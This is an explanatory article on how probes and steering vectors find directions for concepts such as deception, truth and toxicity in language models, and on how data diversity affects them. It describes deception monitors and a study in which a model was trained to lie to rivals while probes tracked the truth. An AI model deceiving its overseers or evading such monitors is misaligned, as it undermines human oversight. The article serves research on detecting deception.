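# Data diversity and separate, steerable directions for safety-relevant concepts in language models

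## Directions, probes and steering vectors

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and much AI safety research works on those numbers instead of on the text. A deception monitor checks them for a pattern associated with lying. An engineer who wants fewer harmful answers may shift the numbers away from a pattern associated with harm. Both techniques usually assume that the concept has its own direction in the space of these numbers, separate from the directions of related concepts. The diversity of the data strongly affects whether such a direction exists and whether anyone can find it.

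### Activations and the last layer

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens and outputs vectors of the same length. The vector a layer computes for a token is called an activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The model learned to compute these activations from a training corpus of 2 trillion tokens.

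After the last layer only a simple step remains. Write f(x) for the final activation of a text x, and g(y) for a vector that the model stores for each token y in its vocabulary. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give the probability that y comes next as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x)

The dot multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If "yes" has a dot product of 3 and "no" has 1, then "yes" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "no". Shifting f(x) by a fixed vector v adds v · g(y) to each token's score, whatever the text was. No such simple rule holds at earlier layers, because more nonlinear processing lies between the activation and the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main theorems about linear structure concern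 the last layer, while experiments tend to find the most accurate probes and the strongest steering in the middle layers.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to word vectors. Researchers noticed around 2013 that "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single vector separated male words from their female counterparts. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to whole models and more abstract concepts. Under this hypothesis, a concept such as sentiment or truth corresponds to a direction in activation space (a vector whose length is ignored), and an activation further along that direction has more of the concept.

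The strong version of the hypothesis covers all the concepts a model uses, and is very likely false. Some models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version covers only some concepts, and Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, because a defender can always call a counterexample an exception. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset for every claim. The choice of concept made a large difference in one of their examples, where researchers used linear classifiers to recover the board from the activations of a small model trained on Othello game records. The classifiers were right 62–75% of the time when they labelled stones as black or white, and 99% of the time when they labelled them as "my stone" or "your stone".

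### Finding a direction and using it

To find a direction, a researcher collects an extraction set, often a few hundred texts, some of which show the concept and some of which do not. The researcher runs each text through the finished model and records an activation, typically at the last token.

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Average the activations with the concept, average those without it, and subtract:

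v = μ₊ − μ₋

The usual alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a score w · h + b for an activation h. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and adjusts w to make the correct labels of the extraction set as probable as possible. The weight vector w then serves as the direction.

Researchers commonly grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A value near 0 means the ordering is almost exactly backwards, so the activations still hold information about the label. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, u · v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.

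Steering uses a direction to change behaviour. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with

h' = h + a·v

where v is the steering vector and a sets the strength. A negative a pushes away from the concept, and a large one tends to spoil the text.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object, although both are lists of, say, 4,096 numbers and people use them interchangeably. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe is a rule for measuring activations. If someone doubles the second number of every two-number activation and adjusts the rest of the network so that its output stays the same, the displacement (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), but probe weights of (1, 1) have to become (1, 0.5) to give the same scores as before. The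 cosine similarity between the displacements that were originally (1, 1) and (1, 0) also falls from 0.71 to 0.45. Such changes are a real concern because the training objective does not fix the ordinary dot product between activations, as *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes.

### Deception and role-play in two dimensions

A simple example is a model whose activations have just two numbers. The first goes up by 1 when a text is deceptive, and the second goes up by 1 when the text contains an instruction to play a role. A researcher looking for the deception direction gets deceptive texts by telling the model to play a con man, and honest texts by asking plain questions. The deceptive texts are then all at (1, 1) and the honest ones at (0, 0).

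The difference of means is (1, 1), which is equally close to the deception and role-play directions. Used as a probe, it scores every deceptive text here above every honest one, but so does any direction (w₁, w₂) with w₁ + w₂ > 0, which is half of all directions. These include the pure role-play direction, (0, 1), and even (−1, 2), which gives deception a negative weight.

The researcher then removes the correlation between deception and the instruction by adding deceptive texts without the instruction, at (1, 0), and honest texts with it, at (0, 1), until all four kinds are equally common. (For paired texts, theorists call the corresponding requirement support variability.) The deceptive mean becomes (1, 0.5) and the honest mean (0, 0.5), so the difference is (1, 0), which lies along the deception axis. The AUROC of each candidate changes as follows.

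| Direction | Linked examples only | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), deception | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), the diagonal | 1 | 0.875 |
| (0, 1), role-play | 1 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 0.25 |

The directions that still separate the texts perfectly are those within 45 degrees of the deception axis. This set is much better but still infinite, so choosing one direction requires a rule in addition to the data. The difference of means is one such rule, and logistic regression is effectively another. On perfectly separable data, logistic regression converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains. In this example, both rules give (1, 0).

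The direction with the widest gap and the difference of means can differ. Suppose the researcher adds only a few counterexamples, so that 90% of deceptive texts and 10% of honest ones have the instruction. The widest gap still lies along (1, 0), because a few points are enough to determine it, but the difference of means is now (1, 0.8). This second direction has an AUROC of 1, yet steering with it adds 0.8 units of role-play for every unit of deception.

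Logistic regression has its own weakness when the directions for two concepts are not at right angles, as Marks and Tegmark describe for truth. Some directions must overlap in this way if a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition). For example, if role-play moves activations by (0.6, 0.8), deception still moves them by (1, 0), and all four kinds of text are equally common, the difference of means is again (1, 0), the correct deception vector. Logistic regression instead picks the direction with the widest gap, (0.8, −0.6). This direction works well for monitoring, since it is at right angles to role-play and a role-play instruction doesn't change the score. But adding it to an activation raises deception and also removes role-play, because it equals 1.25 times the deception vector minus 0.75 times the role-play vector.

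In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, except for a stated remaining freedom. Marconato and colleagues define identifiability for whole models, which are identifiable up to a given equivalence if any two models that give the same probabilities are equivalent in that way. In the right-angled example, the linked texts narrow the separating direction only to half the plane, and all four kinds of text narrow it to a 90-degree range. Adding a rule fixes the direction and leaves only the vector's length free.

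Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case of this kind in real models. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, "the true bit" and "the answer the task calls for" are the same label. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted a truth probe on ally conversations alone. On rival conversations, that probe had an AUROC of 0.006, while a probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as many examples and may be detecting a leftover copy of the bit from the prompt, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separating the two labels. It does show that a good score on the fitting data is little evidence that a probe will work on other data. On Llama-3.1-8B,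 two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

### Four claims that often run together

When someone reports "a deception direction", the phrase can carry any of these claims:

1. The concept is linearly readable: a linear probe can tell whether it is present.
2. The concept is linearly isolable: it has a direction that one can tell apart from those of the concepts it usually occurs with.
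3. The direction is unique, in that the data and the assumptions identify it.
4. Adding the direction changes behaviour as intended.

Some definitions of "represent" require that a concept be steerable. Park and colleagues proposed, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts, a definition under which adding a concept's direction must raise the concept's probability. In much of the probing literature, a concept only has to be readable from the model's activations. It seems safer to treat these as separate claims, since a concept can be readable without being steerable.

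The con-man texts make it possible to detect deception but not to isolate it from other concepts. With all four kinds of text, deception can be isolated, but there is still a range of directions for it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found something similar in practice in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Different prompt formats gave clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, and these vectors steered about equally well.

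The step from a unique direction to an effective one has had the most direct testing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, computed a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ measures how activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a dial. Each setting of λ gives exactly one direction. A very large λ gives the difference of means. A smaller one tilts the direction away from variation unrelated to the label, much as (0.8, −0.6) tilts away from role-play. They tried truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and compared steering effects at an equal disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral sentences. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, though, the best probe shifted the model's answers only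 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment it steered about as well, so the size of the gap depends on the concept. The truthfulness result also means that the four claims are no ladder, because the direction that reads worse can steer better.

Jayabahu found the same reversal in a Gemma model that had only been told to deceive rivals. The probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals predicted the true bit better than the ally-only probe. But on trials where the bit was 1, steering with it moved the share of truthful answers only between 0.37 and 0.52, while steering with the ally-only direction moved it between 0.16 and 0.93.

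Steering sometimes has no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports five families of facts that a small nonlinear classifier could recover from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but for which adding the difference of means had no effect. Its proposed explanation is that the direction does not line up with anything the output step responds to. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found almost no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence on a case and how much steering changed that case.

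*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) gives evidence on the other side. It took the difference of means for 38 datasets in six models and found that cleaner separation between the classes goes with better steering, with a correlation of 0.76. It measured separation as the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the classes. In a simulation where the true direction was known, this ratio also tracked how closely the difference of means matched that direction. So readability helps predict steering, at least across datasets. But the other features in that simulation were random noise unrelated to the label. In the con-man set, the two classes separate as cleanly as possible, and the difference of means is still 45 degrees off.

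### The two points at which data enter

The worked example assumed that the model already had separate directions for deception and role-play. They were hard to tell apart only because of the texts the researcher chose for extraction. A better set of texts fixes this without changing the model.

The training corpus can also keep a model from learning separate directions for deception and role-play. If deception appeared in the corpus only within role-play, training would have done little to make the model distinguish the two. The model might then give every text equal values for both, so that every activation has the form (t, t). A probe could still detect deception well on texts like those in the corpus. But no extraction set could isolate deception, however carefully the researcher balanced the examples, because the model has no second dimension to recover. The model would need further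 training on different text.

Researchers cannot tell which of these has happened from a diagonal direction alone. As a first step, they could run some deceptive texts that lack the instruction through the same model and check whether the activations leave the diagonal.

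## What variety in the training corpus makes a concept linear

Different changes to a training corpus have quite different effects on whether a model forms a linear direction for a concept. If deception appears only within role-play, adding more role-played con men who lie gives the model more examples of the same combination. Adding lies told outside role-play, and role-play without lies, gives it new combinations of the two concepts. For facts, it also matters how often two particular terms, such as "France" and "Paris", appear close together.

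### More examples or more combinations

The best-controlled evidence comes from images, where researchers can choose which concepts appear together. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers on two concepts at a time, such as colour and shape. Each concept had n possible values, so the combinations formed an n × n grid. They trained each network on only k combinations for each value and tested it on the rest. With n = 4 and k = 2, for instance, the training set covered 8 of the 16 cells, and each colour appeared with two of the four shapes. Every cell held many images that differed in properties such as position and rotation.

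The networks were ResNet-50s, a standard image model, with a separate linear classifier for each concept on top of shared features. These features correspond to a language model's activations. Uselis and colleagues trained each network from scratch and reported results from the checkpoint that did best on the test combinations, so the accuracies are somewhat inflated.

Even so, the networks generalised badly when they were trained on few combinations. With n = 3 and k = 2, they classified nearly all images of familiar combinations correctly, but their accuracy at recognising the digit fell by about 78% on new combinations of digit and colour. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one concept fell by only 3% to 17%. This fits the idea that networks rely on whichever concept is easiest to detect.

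Accuracy on new combinations rose when the networks saw more combinations per value (k), and also when each concept had more values (n) and k stayed at n − 1. The number of images stayed fixed in the second experiment, so more data can't explain that gain. But the share of possible combinations that the networks saw also rose, from two thirds at n = 3 to nine tenths at n = 10.

To test the effect of quantity, Uselis and colleagues kept n = 3 and k = 1 and quadrupled the number of images, up to 120,000 for two of the datasets. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. This test is less informative than it looks because, with k = 1, each colour comes with exactly one shape, so a network that uses only colour gets every training answer right however many images are added. The result applies to the corpus in which every liar is a con man, where adding more con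 men would not help. It does not show how much quantity helps once the corpus has a few exceptions.

### From readable to additive features

Uselis and colleagues then examined the features themselves. They asked whether the features were linearly factored, which means that the vector for a combination is a sum of one vector for each concept's value:

z(red, square) = u(red) + v(square)

The two-number model of deception and role-play was additive in this sense, since (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1). The study measured how additive a network was with R², the share of the variation in the features that such sums reproduce, and also measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of different concepts. The results fell into three ranges, depending on how much of the grid the network was trained on.

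| Combinations seen in training | Linear probe fitted on all combinations | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations | Structure of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Chance | Entangled |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% | Partly additive |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Over 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8, concepts nearly at right angles |

Uselis and colleagues call these phases of learning, but they compare finished networks trained on different data, not one network over time.

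The middle row matters most for monitoring and steering. There, a probe can read a concept perfectly even though the concept moves the features differently in different contexts. Suppose a model puts plain honest texts at (0, 0), plain deceptive ones at (1, 0), honest role-play at (0, 1) and deceptive role-play at (1, 2). The first coordinate identifies deception without error. But deception moves activations by (1, 0) without the role-play instruction and by (1, 1) with it, so no single steering vector matches both shifts. The R² of these four points is 0.93, so even in a model well above the 0.8 mark, the direction of the deception shift can differ by 45 degrees between contexts.

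### Why two combinations can be enough

Once features are additive, a researcher needs few combinations to find the concepts in them. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value then suffice to learn a linear classifier that is right on every unseen combination. The reason is that shared values cancel. If a researcher has the vectors for a red circle, a green circle and a green triangle, the red triangle follows:

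z(red, triangle) = z(red, circle) − z(green, circle) + z(green, triangle)

If each value appears in only one combination, nothing cancels. The proof also requires the 2n concept vectors to span 2n − 1 dimensions, which ensures that a linear classifier can tell all the values apart. This condition must fail once n is large enough, because the feature space has a limited number of dimensions.

For two yes-or-no concepts like deception and role-play, two combinations per value already include all four possible combinations, so the theorem adds nothing. Additivity still lets us calculate one combination's vector from the other three. The vector for deceptive role-play equals the vector for plain deception plus the vector for honest role-play minus the vector for plain honesty.

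The theorem assumes a network whose features are already additive, so its requirement applies to the extraction set, not the training data. In the grid experiments, networks had to be trained on more than three quarters of the combinations before their features became strongly additive. A researcher studying such a network needs only two combinations per value in the extraction set.

It is unclear whether the three-quarters figure applies to large models. Uselis and colleagues also tried the two-combination method on image models trained on huge datasets, including CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. The best model for each dataset got more than 90% right on at least one concept, but no model was perfect throughout. Web images cover only a small part of the possible combinations. Even LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned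 images, has few or no melted apples or tiny seats. So partly additive features can apparently arise from data that cover few of the combinations, if the data are large and varied enough in other ways.

### When additive directions are unavoidable

The grid experiments show that networks with additive features did well on new combinations, but not that a network needs such features to do well. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that it does need them, given some strong premises. The theorem covers m yes-or-no concepts and an encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a vector. The encoder stays fixed, and logistic regression on its vectors fits one linear classifier per concept, again finding the widest gap.

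- Allowed training sets: the researcher uses either any 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half, or an anchor combination plus the m combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. Going one over half guarantees that both values of every concept appear.
- Divisibility: for every combination of values, the classifiers assign some region of the vector space to it. This takes at least m dimensions.
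- Transferability: classifiers trained on any allowed set are correct on all the combinations. (This implies divisibility.)
- Stability: classifiers trained on different allowed sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The vectors are therefore additive, and each concept's shift is at right angles to every other concept's shift. Conversely, these two properties together are enough for transfer and stability.

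The proof relies on the anchored sets, in each of which exactly one example has the minority value of, say, deception. This lone example lies on the edge of the gap. Every combination is the lone example in some anchored set, and stability makes the classifier the same in all of them, so every example must lie exactly on an edge and its deception score depends only on deception. The widest-gap direction runs along the shortest line from the lone example to the others. Some algebra shows that this line ends at the example's twin, which differs from it only in deception, so changing deception always adds the same vector. Because changing role-play doesn't change the deception score, the two shifts are perpendicular.

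If the training texts leave out one combination of deception and role-play, a probe can misclassify it. In the earlier example, the two concepts have overlapping directions, with deception at (1, 0) and role-play at (0.6, 0.8). If the training texts are plain honest, plain deceptive and honest role-play, the widest gap between honest and deceptive texts lies along (0.8, −0.6), and a probe using that direction also classifies the missing deceptive role-play correctly. If deceptive role-play replaces honest role-play in training, the widest gap lies along (1, 0) with the cut-off at 0.5, so the probe labels honest role-play as deceptive because it scores 0.6.

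With less overlap, transfer can succeed while stability fails. If role-play moves activations by (0.28, 0.96), both researchers' probes label all four kinds of text correctly, but the probes still point in different directions and give different probabilities. Without stability, the concepts need not be at right angles, and the representations need not be additive. Uselis and colleagues construct two-dimensional arrangements in which linear classifiers get every combination right even though no additive decomposition exists. Decision boundaries can then pass arbitrarily close to the examples, and retraining on another allowed set can divide the space in a completely different way.

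Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that exact stability is an idealisation, and real models only partly achieve it. They tested the CLIP and SigLIP families, which match images with text, and the DINO family. Sums of concept vectors reproduced about 40–60% of the variation in the relevant features, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity between different concepts was 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in a model with random weights. Models whose features were closer to sums of concept vectors also did better on unseen combinations.

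Because the encoder is fixed, the theorem describes only the properties a trained model must have for probes to work from any allowed extraction set. The evidence that a diverse corpus produces such a model comes from the grid experiments, not from the theorem.

### What carrying this over to language assumes

There seems to be no language-model version of the grid experiment yet, so applying these results to deception requires several assumptions.

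The image networks were trained on pictures that each came with a label for every concept. A language model is trained only to predict the next token, so a concept affects training only if it changes what is likely to come next. If two kinds of text always continue in the same way, telling them apart does not reduce the training loss, however many examples of each the corpus contains.

The theorem's linear classifiers correspond roughly to a language model's token vectors g(y), which score the final activation linearly. But the tokens all share one probability distribution, whereas the theorem gives each concept its own. The correspondence also holds only at the last layer.

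Concepts in the grid also combine freely, and each cell has the same number of images. Concepts in text depend on each other much more. For example, a lie requires a speaker who believes something else, and most lies are false, so there are few true statements meant to mislead. Text also contains far more concepts than a picture of a coloured shape, and a model in superposition cannot satisfy divisibility for all of them at once.

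Theories of next-token prediction have their own diversity condition, the spanning condition, which requires the model's vectors to span the whole space. A corpus could meet this condition even if it contained no lies outside role-play.

### How often a fact appears

For facts, researchers can count the relevant words in the corpus. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one from a country to its capital. They asked whether a single linear function describes how a model gets from the subject ("France") to the object ("Paris"). The function takes the subject's activation s in a middle layer and predicts the final-layer activation o that produces the answer:

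o ≈ W s + b

The same matrix W and vector b have to work for every country. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples per relation, by averaging how o responds to small changes in s. They then used the function to edit a subject's activation to try to make the model give a different object, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. Causality is the share of these edits that succeed.

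This kind of linearity differs from a concept direction because W is a matrix of millions of numbers that maps one vector to another. The results apply to deception only by analogy.

Merullo and colleagues studied two open models, OLMo in two sizes, which has public training data, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For OLMo, they could count how often a subject and its object had appeared in the same training sequence at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Average co-occurrence in a relation correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference in OLMo, where a good linear function already existed after 41 billion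 tokens if the relation was common enough.

A model can also recall facts that no single linear function captures. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples, but only 44% of the edits worked. On average, a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times in the training data. By analogy, a language model might handle a rare kind of deception competently without having a direction for it.

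All this evidence is correlational, since Merullo and colleagues did not alter a corpus, and common relations may be simpler in other ways. They also tried to predict word counts from how well the linear functions worked. In relations the predictor had not seen, about 70% of its predictions for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count. But when it predicted how often a particular subject and object co-occurred, it barely beat guessing the average. The link with co-occurrence is therefore clearer for whole relations than for individual pairs.

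Repetition goes with linearity here, though extra images did little in the grid, because the model has to learn something different in each case. Each sentence that mentions France and Paris strengthens an association, and the linear function describes that association across many countries. The extra images repeated combinations in which two concepts were inseparable. Co-occurrence helps a model link two terms but makes it harder to separate two concepts. More lies told in role-play would only add examples of a combination that the corpus already covers well.

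### How a small transformer learns to separate true from false

Truth has no partner word whose appearances researchers could count, but Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest a different regularity in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For instance, a page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

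To check this on real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened (negative), or neither. About 2.1% of the events labelled certain either way were negative. Two events from the same article were both negative about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only indirect evidence that false statements cluster, because a sentence reporting that something did not happen is usually true.

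Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language with this regularity. Each text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that uses the first pair to infer whether the attributes are correct can reduce its loss on the last token by up to one bit. The reduction is largest when half the texts are true and falls to about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, which still leaves a small incentive to represent truth.

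Their simplest model has one layer, in which attention averages a contribution from each token so far. After training, the model handles the first pair in these steps:

1. For the subject "France", the layer adds the remembered attribute, Paris, and subtracts France.
2. For an attribute such as "Rome", it adds the subject that Rome belongs to, Italy, and subtracts Rome.
3. Attention combines the two. For "France Paris" everything cancels, because the layer adds and subtracts both France and Paris. For "France Rome", the remainder is −France + Italy + Paris − Rome.
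4. A normalisation step then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length.

If all the weights equal 1 and the four vectors are at right angles to each other, the remainder has a squared length of 0 for a true pair and 4 for a false one. But before the normalisation, no linear probe can use this difference, because the false pairs surround the true ones.

Normalisation turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. Suppose, as a simplification, that every activation also has a shared part of length 1 that doesn't depend on the facts. In a true text only this part remains, so the activation already has length 1 and rescaling leaves it unchanged. In a false text the activation has length √5, and rescaling it to 1 shrinks the shared part to about 0.45. A probe along the shared part can then separate true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the model's output at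 the first attribute has a linear separator with normalisation but not without it. Rescaling also helps prediction by making the model more confident about the second attribute after a true pair than after a false one.

In a fuller version, they also trained the attention and token vectors, on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage it still predicted the correct attribute even after a false pair. The truth direction emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the model's predictions became less confident after false pairs at about the same time. This order makes sense, since a model can't detect that "France Rome" is false until it has memorised the capital of France.

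False texts had to be present for a truth direction to emerge, but they could be very rare. The direction took longer to emerge with more true texts, and it still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1. A model trained only on true texts could learn to ignore the first pair, since that pair carried no useful information. (When attention was fixed in advance so that the model could not ignore the pair, a truth direction emerged even without false texts.) Removing a small amount of "bad" text would, in this case, remove a direction that a monitor might need.

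Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two stages in small transformers trained on English sentences about facts, one relation at a time. In Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, a probe separated true from false statements of one relation with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Putting two false sentences instead of two true ones before a statement made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. Adding the difference of means between true and false statements tended to make the correct answer more likely again. These results fit the hypothesis, but a model that only imitates the style of its prompt could behave the same way.

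The regularity was perfect in the artificial language and the English sentences, where the first statement was true if and only if the second one was. It was much weaker in the news articles, where clustering only doubled a very small probability. It is still unknown whether such a weak correlation is enough to create a truth direction in a large corpus.

Large models may not progress steadily from memorising claims to separating true from false either. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested successive checkpoints of OLMo 3, a later open model. They gave each checkpoint examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. The checkpoints switched back and forth between following what is true and following what merely sounds true. The 32-billion-parameter version also switched sharply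 in a related test, where it could either do the arithmetic or continue a pattern in the previous answers. It scored 81% at 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and about 82% at 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues think that general and superficial mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which ones prevail. They measured behaviour, not directions, so a truth direction might persist through switches between mechanisms even when the model stops using it. Still, a direction found in one checkpoint may not play the same role in the next.

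### The same question for deception and harm

For deception, the matching regularity would be that lies cluster by speaker, and that recognising a liar helps predict the text that follows. Novels, court records and fraud reports plausibly have this property. But clustering alone would not separate deception from falsehood, because a liar and a mistaken person are both likely to say something false next. The corpus would also need honest mistakes and misleading truths, followed by different kinds of text. For example, a mistaken speaker might accept a correction, while a liar might change the story. To separate deception from role-play, the corpus would need lies in ordinary emails and honest characters in fiction.

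No published experiment appears to have varied the deceptive text in a corpus and measured the resulting directions. One experiment on harm comes close. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The forum's share ranged from 0% to 25%.

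Linear probes for toxicity were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% forum text than in the model trained with none, and more parts of the model specialised in toxicity. Forum text had a much larger effect on steering. Without steering, the model trained with 10% forum text was more toxic than the model trained with none, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. With weak steering against toxicity, their scores fell to 16.3 and 36.3, while general prediction quality dropped by almost the same amount in both. Beyond 10% forum text, the benefit shrank.

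Li and colleagues explain this by saying that more toxic data makes the toxicity direction less entangled with others. But they measured such overlap only in a toy transformer that had to store 12 artificial features in four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the data, its directions overlapped more with the others, and adding data for that group reduced the overlap to about the average for the rest. In the OLMo models, they instead measured how well probes and steering worked. Those results show that toxicity became easier to detect and steer, but they don't show whether it became separable from concepts it often occurs with, such as anger or crude language.

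It also changed several kinds of variety at once. The forum posts added both more toxic examples and a new style, and the two mostly occurred together in the combined corpus. Based on the grid, this should have made toxicity and style hard to separate. But the probes improved on machine-generated statements that were not forum posts, so the model learned more than the forum's style.

A cleaner test would keep the amount of toxic text fixed and vary only its styles and topics. The same design would work for deception. Researchers could train two small models on the same number of lies, one with lies only in role-play and the other with lies across letters, interviews and fiction. They could then check which model has a separate direction for deception.

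## What next-token prediction fixes and what it leaves free

Training rewards a language model only for its predictions, so two models could make identical predictions with different activations. If such models could differ in whether they have a deception direction, finding one would depend partly on luck. A theorem rules out this difference at the last layer, provided that the models' vectors span the whole activation space. It does not guarantee that any of these models has a separate direction for deception.

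### The spanning condition

As before, p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x), where the final activation f(x) and the token vector g(y) have d numbers each. Only the differences between token vectors matter for prediction. Adding the same vector c to every g(y) raises every token's score by f(x) · c, and dividing by Z(x) cancels the change. We can therefore pick any reference token y₀ and work with

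g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀)

A set of vectors spans a space if weighted sums of them can reach every point in it. The spanning condition, which papers call the diversity condition, has two parts in the version that Marconato and colleagues use:

- The activations f(x), taken over all possible texts, span all d dimensions.
- The differences g₀(y), taken over all tokens, also span all d dimensions.

The second part requires at least d + 1 tokens. Language models usually have far more. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand dimensions.

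### Why equal predictions force a linear relationship

Under this condition, two models with the same predictions have the same final activations up to an invertible linear map. Marconato and colleagues credit the result to Roeder and colleagues (2021) and Khemakhem and colleagues (2020). The proof starts with two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), that have the same vocabulary and the same d and give equal probabilities for every text, where (f, g) meets the spanning condition.

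1. Subtracting log-probabilities removes Z(x), because log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · g₀(y). The models agree on the left-hand side, so f(x) · g₀(y) = f′(x) · g₀′(y) for every text and token.
2. Choose d tokens whose differences g₀(y) span the space, and make these differences the columns of a matrix G. Make the same tokens' differences in the other model the columns of G′. Step 1 then becomes Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x), where ᵀ swaps rows and columns.
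3. Because the columns of G span the space, Gᵀ has an inverse. So f(x) = M f′(x), where M = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G′ᵀ is the same for every text.
4. The activations f(x) fill all d dimensions. They could not do so if M flattened any dimension, so M is invertible.
5. Putting f(x) = M f′(x) back into step 1 gives g₀′(y) = Mᵀg₀(y), so the token differences also match up to a linear map.

The right-angled version of the deception example, where role-play moves activations by (0, 1), and the overlapping version, where it moves them by (0.6, 0.8), can therefore make identical predictions. If a token's difference vector is (1, 0) in the right-angled model, the matching vector in the overlapping model is (1, −0.75). Deceptive role-play is at (1, 1) in the right-angled model and (1.6, 0.8) in the overlapping one, and its dot product with the token's difference vector is 1 in both.

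Equal predictions therefore fix whether two concepts have separate directions, since an invertible map never merges two directions into one, but they don't fix the angle between those directions. Steering at this layer also carries over, because adding v to f′(x) has exactly the same effect on the probabilities as adding Mv to f(x).

Within a single model, step 1 also gives d equations for the d numbers in the final activation f(x), so f(x) is a linear function of the log-probabilities of d + 1 tokens. Any linear probe on the last layer could therefore use those log-probabilities instead, and the last layer can separate deception from role-play only if the two affect the next-token probabilities differently.

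### When the vectors do not fill the space

Marconato and colleagues give a small example of what can happen without the spanning condition. Its vocabulary has three tokens, with vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the first token is the reference, the differences are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lie on one line.

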